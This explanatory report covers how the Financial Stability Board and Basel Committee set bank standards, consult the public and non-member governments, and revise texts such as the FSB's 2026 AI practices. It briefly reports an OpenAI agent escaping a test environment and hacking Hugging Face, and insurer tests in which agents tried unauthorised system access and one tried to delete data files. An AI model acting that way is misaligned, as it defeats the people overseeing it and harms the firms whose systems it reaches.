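# How the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee consult non-members, and whether frontier AI safety standards could spread the same way

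## What are the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are international bodies of finance officials, both with headquarters in Basel, Switzerland. The Basel Committee writes standards for banks, especially on how much capital a bank must have to absorb its losses. The FSB looks for weak points in the financial system as a whole and coordinates the bodies that write rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. Each has officials from about two dozen jurisdictions, meaning countries or territories with their own regulators, such as Hong Kong. These officials agree on texts that they want the rest of the world to use too. Both bodies are club standard-setters, meaning that they pick their members and write rules for use beyond them. Most countries belong to neither, but many of these non-members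 regulate their banks by rules based on the Basel Committee's standards.

### The Basel Committee

The Committee was created in response to a bank failure. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt at 4:30 p.m. Other banks had already paid it Deutsche Marks that day and expected dollars in return in New York, where it was still morning, but the dollars never arrived. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of eleven rich countries, had set up a standing committee of supervisors at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks. In his history of the Committee, the economist Charles Goodhart finds that the governors worried most about the Herstatt collapse, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international capital flows could last. The Committee's first paper, the "Concordat"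 of 1975, dealt with the narrower question of which country's supervisor is responsible for a bank's branches abroad.

The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including four from the United States. All are central banks or bank supervisors. The BIS has suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings and services. Under the Committee's Charter, last updated in June 2018, the criterion for new members is the importance of their national banking sector to international financial stability (Basel Committee, 2018). Population is not considered, which is why Luxembourg is a member and Nigeria is not.

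The Committee decides by consensus, without a vote, so a determined member can delay a text. For major decisions it also seeks the endorsement of the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision. This group consists of the central bank governors and chief supervisors of the same member jurisdictions, who are in practice the superiors of the officials who negotiate the standards.

### The Financial Stability Board

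The FSB also arose from financial crises. After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7) asked Hans Tietmeyer, then president of the German Bundesbank, how authorities could cooperate better. On his recommendation, they founded the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999. In April 2009, during a much larger crisis, the leaders of the G20 replaced the Forum with the FSB at their London summit, and that September they endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh. The FSB became an association under Swiss law in 2013, which gave it legal personality (FSB, 2018).

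Most of the FSB's work is coordination. Under its *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), it develops standards itself only to fill gaps left by other bodies or to address matters that cut across sectors. The Basel Committee, itself a member of the FSB, therefore remains responsible for bank capital standards. The FSB's own output includes principles for winding up a failing bank and an annual list of the banks whose collapse would do the most damage worldwide. The FSB (2026) also committed in its work programme for the year to report on private credit, digital assets and financial firms' use of artificial intelligence.

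The Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, also works by consensus. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* lists 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions and another 14 from international institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and other standard-setters. In its press notes, the FSB (2025) counts 24 countries and jurisdictions because it leaves out the European Union, which has its own seats. A jurisdiction's number of seats depends on the size of its economy, its financial markets and how it divides responsibility for financial stability. The United States, China and India have three each, while Hong Kong and Singapore have one each. Because the Plenary does not vote, an additional seat only lets a jurisdiction send another representative. The FSB still lists Russia as a member, although Russian authorities have agreed not to attend meetings for now.

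The FSB is closely tied to the G20, whose leaders gave it its mandate. It reports on its progress to them and their finance ministers, and its Plenary approved a 2026 work programme that included deliverables for the American presidency of the G20. All nineteen countries that belong to the G20 in their own right are members of the FSB, as are Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. The Basel Committee is less closely tied to the G20 and answers to its governors and heads of supervision, though it also sends the G20 regular updates. Its members come from the same jurisdictions as the FSB's, plus Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden.

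### The enlargement of 2009

Before the 2008 crisis, both bodies drew their members mostly from rich countries. The Forum had members from twelve countries and territories, and the Basel Committee had members from thirteen countries, namely the G10, Luxembourg and Spain. The crisis broke out in the banking systems that these members supervised, and the G20, which includes the large emerging economies, replaced the G7 as the place where leaders dealt with it. The Forum fit awkwardly with this change because its mandate came from the G7.

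Investment Executive reported that the Forum decided in March 2009 to invite every G20 country that was not yet a member: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Spain and the European Commission joined with them. This doubled the number of member countries and territories from 12 to 24, where it has stayed. The Basel Committee admitted the same 11 emerging economies in 2009, along with Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore. It reached its present size after a smaller enlargement in 2014.

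The Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee have expanded their membership on a large scale only once, under pressure from a crisis, and they admitted economies too big to leave out. Chile, Nigeria and Vietnam remained outside both bodies.

### Basel I, II and III

The Committee is best known for its three successive sets of capital standards. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to pay back, mainly its shareholders' money. When loans go bad, shareholders lose money first, and depositors are safe as long as the capital lasts.

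Basel I dates from July 1988. The Latin American debt crisis had begun a few years earlier, and the Committee's members feared that the capital of the big international banks was shrinking just as their risks grew. They also had a commercial motive, because a bank whose home regulator required little capital could undercut its foreign rivals. The accord called for banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Risk-weighting counts risky assets in full and safe ones for little or nothing. The Basel Committee writes in its own history that virtually all countries with active international banks, members or not, introduced the framework. A 1996 amendment added the risk of losses on traded securities and, for the first time, let banks use their own statistical models to measure part of the requirement.

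Basel II, which the Committee proposed in 1999 and released in June 2004, was meant to tie the weights more closely to real risk. It had three "pillars": the minimum capital requirement, supervisors' review of each bank's own risk assessment, and public disclosure, so that investors could judge a bank's risks. It also widened the use of banks' internal models, with supervisors' approval. A bank active in several countries might need that approval in each one, and supervisors had to work together far more than before.

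Basel III is the Committee's response to the 2008 crisis, which banks had entered with too much debt and too little cash. The governors and heads of supervision announced the higher minimums in September 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed the package in Seoul in November, a month before the Committee formally agreed to it. Basel III puts more weight on common equity, the most loss-absorbing kind of capital, and adds buffers on top of the minimum. A leverage ratio compares capital with all of a bank's assets, whatever their risk weights. One of the liquidity rules requires banks to hold enough cash and saleable assets to survive 30 days of stress, and the largest banks face a capital surcharge. The Committee finished the package only in 2017. It had found worrying differences in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets, and it set a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can lower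 its capital requirement.

### A capital ratio worked through

A hypothetical bank has €170 billion of assets and €158 billion of deposits and other debts. The remaining €12 billion is its capital, which for simplicity is all common equity.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | €50bn | 0% | €0 |
| Home loans | €40bn | 50% | €20bn |
| Business loans | €80bn | 100% | €80bn |
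| Total | €170bn | | €100bn |

The capital ratio is 12 divided by 100, or 12%. Suppose the minimum is 8% and the regulator wants a buffer of two percentage points above it, so any ratio over 10% is enough.

Now the bank sells some of its bonds at a loss of €3 billion, so its capital falls to €9 billion. Its risk-weighted assets stay at €100 billion, because bonds and cash both have a risk weight of zero. Its capital ratio is now 9%, which is still above the minimum, but the bank has used part of its buffer. The rules therefore restrict what it may pay out, and dividends and bonuses shrink until it has rebuilt the buffer from its profits.

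A further loss of €2 billion leaves the bank with €7 billion and a ratio of 7%, which is €1 billion short of the 8% minimum. It can raise that €1 billion by selling new shares, if it can find buyers. Otherwise it has to shed €12.5 billion of business loans, by selling them or not renewing them when they mature. That would cut the denominator to €87.5 billion, of which €7 billion is 8%. Selling more government bonds would not help, because they add nothing to the denominator. If the bank can neither raise the capital nor shed the loans, its supervisor can step in under domestic law and eventually close it.

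The weights strongly affect how much capital a bank needs, and the Committee sets them in detail. In November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), it agreed that supervisors may let banks apply a 0% weight to claims on IDB Invest, a development lender for Latin America and the Caribbean. With a 100% weight and an 8% minimum, a bank needs €80 million of capital for every €1 billion it lends, while with a 0% weight it needs only what the leverage ratio requires.

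### Rules without legal force

The Basel Committee cannot make the bank in this example do anything. Under its Charter, its decisions "do not have legal force". The FSB's Charter likewise creates no legal rights or obligations, and the Articles of Association that the FSB (2013) adopted also let a member recuse itself at any time from work that does not fit its own law or policy. Both bodies produce soft law, meaning agreed rules that bind nobody until a jurisdiction puts them into its own law or supervision.

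The capital surcharge on the largest banks shows how an international standard reaches a bank through national law. The Basel text sorts these banks into five categories, with extra common equity of between 1% and 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. The European Union wrote the surcharge into its Capital Requirements Directive in 2013, and France carried the directive over into French law, under which the French supervisor applies the surcharge to named banks. Each November the FSB publishes the list of banks and categories, after consulting the Basel Committee and national authorities. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved up a category in the November 2026 list, which raises its surcharge from 1.5% to 2% from January 2028. French law requires the bank to hold this extra capital, which is €500 million of shareholders'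 money for every €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. National authorities also have some discretion. The Japanese bank MUFG moved down a category in the same list, but its authority may still delay the reduction in its surcharge.

Members of both bodies have at least made commitments. Basel Committee members agree to bring its standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to let their peers check the result. The standards are minimums, which members may exceed. Between 2012 and 2016 the Committee reviewed the risk-based capital rules of every member jurisdiction, and many corrected their rules during the review. Some jurisdictions found the reviews too mechanical, according to *Basel Committee at 50*, published by NCAER, an Indian economic research institute.

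Members do not always keep such promises. A review group under Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, reported in October 2026 on why members delay or drop FSB recommendations. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the group found that the main reasons were domestic, namely differences in legal frameworks, market structures and political capacity. But it also faulted the FSB for not always taking such differences into account when drafting. For new risks, it advised the FSB to start with high-level principles and add detailed requirements as understanding grows. These findings concern members, who helped write the recommendations. Non-members that adopt a Basel standard do so without having made any such commitment.

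### Club and treaty body

The obvious alternative to such a club is a treaty body open to every state. In the International Civil Aviation Organization, for instance, 193 states are bound by a convention, and each has one vote in the assembly that elects the governing council. Such a body can claim to be representative, because the governments that must live with the rules have consented to the arrangement and have a say in who runs it. The argument for the club is that a few dozen senior supervisors with expertise and the authority to commit their institutions can settle a text quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Basel III supports the claim about speed, since the Committee published it 27 months after Lehman Brothers failed, but thirteen countries took five years to get Basel II from a proposal to a final text. A shared sense of emergency may explain the pace of 2010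 better than small membership does, especially since the membership had just doubled. Outsiders have no equivalent of a vote in the club, which instead consults them through public comment on its drafts and through regional groups in which the FSB meets authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions.

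## What does public consultation involve, and does it change the rules?

Public comment is the only stage in writing a Basel Committee or FSB text that is open to everyone. The body publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments before a deadline, and the members then settle the final text among themselves. Drafts do change after comment, though mostly in their details, and it is often hard to tell whether the comments or something else caused a change.

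### From working group to final text

A Basel standard starts in a working group. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, experts from member institutions do the technical work there to support permanent groups of senior staff who report to the Committee. Non-member authorities can take part as observers, one of several channels between governments alongside public comment.

For a major standard, the Committee also runs an impact study. Banks apply the draft rule to their own loans and report how much capital they would need, and the Committee uses the results to adjust the numbers in the rule. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries took part in the third such study for Basel II, many of them from outside the Committee's membership. Taking part may give a bank more influence over a standard than writing a letter, because the Committee depends on banks for the data.

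Once the members agree on a draft, the Committee publishes it and invites comments. The normal comment period is 90 calendar days, or 45 for technical amendments to a standard, and the Committee can shorten or lengthen either in exceptional cases. The Basel Committee (2025) allowed 90 days, from 5 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, for comments on a proposed machine-readable format for banks' disclosures. It allowed 120 days, from 26 February to 26 June 2026, for comments on a reorganisation of all its guidelines that cut their volume by about 75%. The Committee generally publishes the responses on its website unless a respondent asks for confidentiality.

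The Charter makes this process compulsory only for standards, which the Committee expects its members to implement in full. Public consultation is optional for guidelines, which explain how to apply the standards, and for sound practices, which describe what supervisors and banks already do. The Committee did consult on the reorganised guidelines.

When the comment period ends, the Committee's members revise the draft, agree on the final text and, if the decision is major, send it to the governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. The Charter does not oblige the Committee to answer comments, explain why it rejected them, or consult again if it rewrites the draft, and nobody can take it to court for ignoring a comment. The Committee consulted three times on Basel II, but it did so by choice. An American regulator, by contrast, must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike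 down its rule if it does not.

The FSB has even more freedom. Its Charter commits it to consulting widely, including with private firms and non-member authorities, but sets no standard comment period. Respondents have no right to a reply, because the Charter creates no legal rights. A particular case is therefore the best guide to what the FSB does with comments.

### The FSB's practices for AI

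The FSB's draft advice on how banks, insurers and other financial firms should adopt AI came out on 10 June 2026. The document, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is about sixty pages long and contains 12 practices. Four concern the governance of the whole firm, such as the board's responsibility for deciding how much AI to use and for what. The other eight concern individual uses of AI. A firm should assess the risks of each use before it starts, check the quality of the data, test performance, keep humans in charge, and guard against cyberattacks and dependence on outside suppliers.

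The FSB called the list a "menu" and wrote that it did not intend to establish an international standard. A small firm, or one that uses AI only for minor tasks, could adopt just the relevant practices or modify them. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not design the list for the risks of frontier AI models, although some of the practices would help with those too.

Firms still had reason to care about the wording. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, says the practices are likely to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. Supervisors can now use the practices as a list of questions to ask a bank about its AI systems, whether or not the bank's country belongs to the FSB.

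Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the group that prepared the draft. Singapore has only one seat in the Plenary, so her role shows that a small member can have a large part in the drafting. The group also took suggestions from financial institutions and their technology vendors before it published anything. Some of the firms that could comment in June had therefore already had a chance to influence the draft.

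The public had 42 days to comment, until 22 July, which is less than half the Basel Committee's normal period. The FSB (2026) had already scheduled the final report for October when it announced the consultation. Six weeks is enough for a large bank with a regulatory affairs department, but it is much harder for a small central bank where the few people who would write the response also supervise the banks.

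The FSB asked respondents seven questions. They covered whether the draft described benefits and risks correctly, whether the practices were clear and flexible enough, whether they struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms of it, and whether the case studies and glossary were adequate. These questions were aimed at improving the list of practices. None was about whether the practices would suit countries with small financial sectors or few supervisors, though respondents could raise that anyway.

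### Who responded

The FSB (2026) published a list of 123 responses that names the respondents but doesn't give their countries or categories, so the sorting below is based on what each respondent is or appears to be. Some cases are debatable.

| Type of respondent | Responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology suppliers, consultants and others | 53 | Dynamo AI, Elliptic, Sia Partners |
| Trade associations | 29 | American Bankers Association, Insurance Europe, Brazilian Federation of Banks |
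| Financial firms | 19 | JPMorgan Chase, Visa, Nedbank |
| Individuals | 17 | |
| Public authorities | 3 | Bank of Russia, South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Public-interest groups on finance | 2 | Better Markets, Finance Watch |

Only 11 banks responded in their own name. They include large banks such as JPMorgan Chase, Crédit Agricole and UBS, but also two small American lenders, Friendship State Bank and Commencement Bank. The largest group of respondents consists mainly of companies that sell AI tools or advice about them. These companies have a commercial interest of their own, since a practice under which banks document, test and monitor their AI systems also gives banks a reason to buy software for doing so.

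The big banks mostly speak through their associations, so the number of letters is a poor guide to how many firms or independent opinions are behind them. An association's letter may represent hundreds of firms, and letters from different associations are not always independent. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large financial firms from around the world, welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI can itself create risks, because this gave "a more balanced perspective on AI adoption". The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents firms in the capital markets, welcomed the same point for the same reason, in almost the same words (GFMA 2026). The two associations may have coordinated their letters, or one may have borrowed from the other.

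The list is more lopsided by geography. All three public authorities on it come from FSB member jurisdictions, so it includes no central bank or financial regulator from a non-member. Most of the respondents whose home is clear from their names also come from member jurisdictions, including four from South Africa and four from Brazil. Philippine National Bank is an exception, though it responded through its New York branch. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators mainly from developing countries, also wrote to the FSB and could speak for many non-members.

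Non-member regulators may have had views despite their absence from the published responses. They can speak to the FSB privately, and the FSB leaves responses off its website when respondents ask. But a government that commented only through the public process would have been unusual in this consultation.

### What changed between June and October

The FSB published the final report on 15 October 2026, 85 days after the deadline for comments. The report kept the 12 practices, which remain voluntary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the result as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their circumstances and build into their existing frameworks. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on documentation, transparency, third-party risks and agentic AI.

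The clearest changes concern agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out a series of tasks with little human supervision. The June draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to AI agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The FSB dropped this idea. It instead said firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also warned in the final text that an agent's behaviour can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

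This changes how a firm should think about control. An employee who has passed a background check and a probation period will probably behave next month much as he did last month. A firm that assumes the same of an agent may stop watching it too early. One life insurer in the FSB's case studies found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

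| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of practices | 12 | 12 |
| Status | Voluntary menu | Voluntary toolkit |
| How to regard AI agents | Firms may treat them as "synthetic employees" | Firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |
| Human approval | Required for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
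| Human oversight | Suited to the risk and autonomy of each use | The same, with more intensive oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses |
| Workforce planning | No separate practice | No separate practice |

The FSB had already told firms in the draft to set boundaries for agents and to require human approval for risky actions, so its changes on approval and oversight refine that advice rather than reverse it.

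### Did the letters cause the changes?

The FSB gave three reasons for strengthening the text on agents: the feedback on its draft, financial firms' growing interest in the technology, and its distinct risks and controls. Only the feedback came from the consultation. In July, while the comment period was still open, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so regulators could have learned from the news that agents do unexpected things. The consultation probably contributed to the change, but the published reasons don't show how much.

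Individual respondents' requests are a little more informative. The International Capital Market Association, which represents bond market firms, suggested a separate practice on workforce planning. It had in mind continuous training for staff at all levels, because so much of the draft was about senior managers (ICMA 2026). The final 12 practices do not include one on workforce planning.

GFMA asked the FSB to keep the text principles-based and proportionate, and not to let its practices and case studies turn into prescriptive requirements. Both the draft and the final report fit that request very well, and the FSB had already said in the draft that it did not want to be prescriptive. If GFMA had any influence here, it was by defending a text it liked or by making its views known before June, and neither would show up in a comparison of the draft with the final report.

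The IIF's main request was also modest. It found the draft fair and balanced, and suggested that the FSB mention the use of AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and fraud. The draft had already mentioned both. The final report lists a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI, so the IIF's suggestion changed the wording of one sentence at most.

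So the case doesn't support the idea that industry used the comment period to weaken the practices, and the text on agents became stricter. But this is weak evidence about bank lobbying in general, because the practices are voluntary and cost a bank little. Banks have far more reason to fight an increase in capital requirements.

### Capture and its limits

Critics of public comment often argue that large banks use it to write their own rules. These banks can afford specialists who understand a complicated draft, and a lower capital requirement may be worth billions to them. The people who would pay for a bank failure, including taxpayers and depositors, are numerous, and most do not know a consultation is happening. Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

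Basel II is the main test case, and two political scientists drew different conclusions from it in the same year. Ranjit Lall argued in *From failure to failure* (2012) that large international banks shaped the accord because they reached the regulators first. By the time smaller banks and developing countries understood what was at stake, the Committee had already made the basic choices. On this account, the comment period comes too late to matter much, so evidence that late comment letters failed doesn't show that the Committee avoided capture.

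Kevin Young's *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012) compared what the industry wanted during the making of Basel II with what the Committee did. It found that private groups had very good access to the Committee, but that their influence varied a great deal and they often failed to get what they asked for. Critics had too readily taken access, which is easy to observe, as proof of influence.

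The treatment of banks' own models shows why both readings are possible. The industry wanted the Committee to let banks calculate their capital for credit risk with full models of their loan portfolios. The Committee refused. Instead it let approved banks estimate some of the inputs, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, for a formula that the Committee controlled. The banks did not get what they had asked for, but they did get a new way to lower their capital requirements, which the Committee later had to limit with a floor. Young's evidence makes it hard to believe that the Committee simply did what the industry asked. But it does not fully answer Lall, since banks can lose many particular arguments and still benefit from having chosen the subject.

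Young and Stefano Pagliari later studied who writes to financial regulators. Their work on comment letters, including *The interest ecology of financial regulation* (2016), shows that the regulated industry is heavily represented, while consumer groups, trade unions and other non-governmental organisations are scarce. Businesses outside finance also write, but they often support the banks, because they are the banks' customers and expect stricter rules to make their loans or hedges more expensive. In *Leveraged Interests* (2014), Pagliari and Young argued that such allies make the financial industry more effective. A regulator can discount a bank's complaint about its own profits more easily than a manufacturer's complaint about the cost of credit.

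The responses on AI partly fit this pattern. Only two of the 123 came from established public-interest groups that work on finance. But financial firms and trade associations together sent 48, or 39%, and technology suppliers and consultants sent more. New subjects attract other lobbies, which may not want the same rules as the banks.

### The trade finance change of 2011

The Committee has at least once changed its rules out of concern for countries that had no seat on it. The change concerned letters of credit, which allow trade between firms that do not trust each other. An importer's bank promises to pay the exporter once the shipping documents arrive. If the exporter does not trust that bank either, a larger international bank can "confirm" the letter by adding its own promise to pay. Importers in poor countries depend heavily on these confirmations, and the confirming bank must hold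 capital against each one.

After the 2008 crisis, the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association whose members include the large trade banks, complained that the Basel rules treated trade finance instruments as riskier than they were. The World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) shared the worry that poor countries would lose access to trade finance. At their Seoul summit in November 2010, the G20 leaders called for an assessment of how financial regulation affected trade finance. The Basel Committee then reviewed its rules in consultation with the three organisations and announced two changes in October 2011.

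One change removed a floor on risk weights. Under the simpler of Basel II's approaches to credit risk, a bank without a credit rating could not have a lower risk weight than its government, and a government without a rating had a weight of 100%. Suppose an international bank confirms a $1 million letter of credit from an unrated bank in a country whose government is also unrated. The rules counted 20% of a short-term letter, or $200,000, as an exposure. At a risk weight of 100% and a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the confirming bank needed $16,000 of capital. Depending on which method the regulator had chosen for banks, removing the floor could lower the risk weight to 50%, or to 20% for claims of up to three months. The confirming bank would then need $8,000 or $3,200.

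The other change concerned banks that use their own models. These banks must hold more capital against longer loans, and the rules generally treated anything shorter than a year as if it lasted a year, although a letter of credit often lasts only a few months. Some national regulators had already used their discretion to waive this floor, and the Committee now waived it for letters of credit everywhere. The resulting reduction in capital depends on how likely the importer's bank is to default. Basel II's formula implies that capital for a three-month exposure falls by about 29% if that bank has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year, 13% if the chance is 1%, and 7% if it is 5%. The waiver therefore helped least with riskier banks, which are more common in the countries that prompted the review.

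The Committee turned down another request in 2011 but granted it in January 2014. The new leverage ratio counted letters of credit at their full value, while the risk-based rules counted short-term ones at 20%. Trade banks wanted the leverage ratio to use the lower figure too. The Committee initially refused because a leverage ratio is meant to ignore differences in risk.

Here the interests of poor importers and large banks aligned, much as Pagliari and Young would predict for a successful campaign. The banks stood to save capital and had the default records to support their case, while the World Bank and the WTO could explain why it mattered for development. No low-income country sat on the Committee that made the decision, so if those countries had wanted something that cost the large banks money, they would have needed other allies.

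## How are non-member governments consulted?

The FSB consults non-member governments mainly through six Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs), where their officials meet FSB members from the same region, usually twice a year. The Basel Committee has one worldwide group for the same purpose, along with several looser channels. Non-members can speak in all of these forums, and some also join the working groups that draft FSB texts, but only members make the final decisions. It is hard to establish how often what non-members say changes the outcome, partly because both bodies meet in private.

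### The six groups

The FSB committed itself to regional outreach in its first Charter, in 2009, and announced a plan for regional groups in November 2010. Mario Draghi, then its chair, said in the announcement (Mondo Visione, *Financial Stability Board Proposes To Establish Regional Consultative Groups*, 2010) that the groups would broaden the input into the FSB's deliberations and, by extension, the implementation of its policies. The FSB's news list, *RCGs*, reports that the Plenary approved the final arrangements in Paris and that the groups held their first meetings in Seoul, Mexico City, Luxembourg, Abu Dhabi, Moscow and Pretoria.

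Under the FSB's Charter, members and non-members use the groups to discuss the FSB's current and planned initiatives, promote the implementation of international financial policy in their region, and share their views on weaknesses in the financial system and what to do about them. These roles are a little awkward to combine, because the same officials have to criticise a policy and then promote it at home. Under the 2010 plan, countries in the groups were also expected to implement international standards and undergo assessments by the IMF and the World Bank.

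The groups are senior bodies. The plan called for officials of the same rank as those in the Plenary, such as central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers. The table gives the size of each group and its co-chairs as of August 2026.

| Group | FSB members | Non-members | Co-chair from a member | Co-chair from a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 5 | 17 | Lisa Cook, US Federal Reserve | Jide Lewis, Bank of Jamaica |
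| Asia | 8 | 9 | Michele Bullock, Reserve Bank of Australia | Pham Thanh Ha, State Bank of Vietnam |
| Commonwealth of Independent States (former Soviet republics) | 1 | 5 | Alexey Moiseev, Russian finance ministry | Armen Nurbekyan, Central Bank of Armenia |
| Europe | 7 | 17 | Antoine Martin, Swiss National Bank | Marja Nykänen, Bank of Finland |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2 | 11 | Fatih Karahan, Central Bank of Türkiye | Hassan Abdalla, Central Bank of Egypt |
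| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1 | 10 | Lesetja Kganyago, South African Reserve Bank | Denny Kalyalya, Bank of Zambia |

The FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* lists 69 non-member countries and territories in total, close to the FSB's usual figure of about 70. In 2017 the figure was about 65, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB RCG for Europe discusses regional financial developments*. The African group also includes two regional central banks, which together serve 14 countries in West and Central Africa that are not listed separately.

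About 90 members of the United Nations are not on any list, even counting countries represented through these two central banks. They include Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which together have more than 400 million people. Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, with about 200,000 people in total, all belong to the Americas group. This makes sense for watching financial risks, since many investment funds and insurers are legally based on these islands, but less sense for finding out whether a rule would work in a large, poor country with few supervisors. The Charter tells the FSB to reach out to countries outside the groups but creates no standing forum for them.

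Non-members also differ widely in their links to the Plenary. Of the 17 non-member countries in the European group, 13 belong to the European Union, which has its own seats there. The Bank of Finland has an indirect link because it is part of the euro area's system of central banks and the European Central Bank sits in the Plenary, while the Bank of Zambia has no such link.

### From a regional meeting to the Plenary

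In each group, the non-members choose one co-chair and the FSB members choose the other, both for two-year terms. Under the 2010 plan, the member co-chair was to introduce the group's papers at the Plenary, so even a paper written by non-members would have reached the Plenary through a member. Since 2014, however, non-member co-chairs have had a standing invitation to Plenary meetings, where they can speak for themselves. The FSB's current procedural guidelines contain no rule about who introduces a group's papers.

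Most non-members see the Plenary's papers only after it has met. Members normally receive them at least eight weekdays before a meeting. Under its *Procedural Guidelines* (2021), the FSB shares a selection of the papers with the regional groups within 14 days after the meeting, and any member can object beforehand to sharing a particular paper. The Plenary may therefore have already adopted a paper by the time the Central Bank of Kenya, for example, reads it. Non-member co-chairs who attend the Plenary get all the papers when the members do, so at most six officials from non-members can react to a text at the Plenary level before the decision.

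Suppose the Financial Stability Board drafts a recommendation on stablecoins, which are digital tokens that issuers promise to keep at the value of a currency such as the dollar, and Kenya's central bank thinks the draft is too demanding for a small supervisor. The bank can say so at a meeting of the Sub-Saharan group, and the group's Zambian co-chair can repeat the objection at the Plenary. But the Plenary can still adopt the text, because consensus requires only the members to agree. South Africa is a member and could hold up the text, so Kenya's best chance is to persuade South Africa.

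A non-member's influence therefore depends on which FSB members are in its regional group. Vietnam's group has eight members that could support it, while Kenya's has one. The FSB's *RCG Co-Chairs* shows that Kganyago has been the African group's member co-chair since the group began in July 2011, while seven officials have held the non-member post. Armenia and Kazakhstan are worse off because the only FSB member in their group is Russia, whose authorities currently stay away from FSB meetings. Ukraine provided that group's first non-member co-chair but now belongs to the European group.

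A place in a working group probably gives a non-member more influence than a speech in the Plenary, because working groups write the drafts. Under the FSB's rules, the chair of a working group, who comes from a member jurisdiction, decides who joins it. Places normally go to members, but the chair can include non-members with useful expertise. Non-members may also attend meetings of the FSB's standing committees if the chair invites them, and their regional group can suggest topics for the Plenary. Like anyone else, they can send written comments on a published draft. Under the guidelines, the comment period is normally 60 days and the FSB should report how it dealt with the comments, though it allowed less time for comments on its practices on AI.

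Non-members cannot insist on any of these things. Only the Plenary can adopt a text, approve the work programme or admit a new member.

### What happens at the meetings

The meetings mix consultation with promotion. When the Asian group met in Colombo, members discussed how they could contribute to the FSB's work on emerging economies, according to Finextra's *FSB Asia addresses cross-border payments, AI and climate change*. They also discussed how to promote the FSB's crypto-asset rules across the region.

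Sometimes a group meets early enough to influence the FSB's decisions. The European group met in Basel on 5 and 6 November 2025 and discussed cyber risks, stablecoins, preparations for winding up failing banks and the FSB's priorities for 2026 (FSB, 2025). The Plenary approved the FSB's 2026 work programme in Riyadh about two weeks later. Staff had presumably drafted most of the programme before the Basel meeting, but the European non-members could still object while it was a draft.

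Some of the topics the regional groups discuss come from outside the FSB's own programme. According to the FSB's *Other Meetings*, the Sub-Saharan group discussed financial scams and fraud prevention in Cape Town. Scams and fraud are a daily problem for supervisors in countries where people bank by mobile phone, but they are not closely related to the FSB's main work of preventing financial crises. The groups also do some research. The Americas group has a working group on non-bank lending, and the FSB's *RCGs* includes its fifth report on the subject.

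### The reviews of 2014 and 2020

The FSB has twice reviewed the position of non-members and emerging economies. The first review (FSB, 2014) aimed to strengthen the voice of emerging and developing economies while keeping the FSB's decision-making effective. It gave a second Plenary seat to each of five members: Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Under the procedural guidelines, one of a country's two officials normally sits at the back but has the same rights as those at the table.

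No non-member gained a seat, but their co-chairs did get the standing invitation. The FSB also promised to make more use of the Charter's existing provisions for including non-members in committees and working groups. The review thus helped emerging economies already in the FSB more visibly than those outside.

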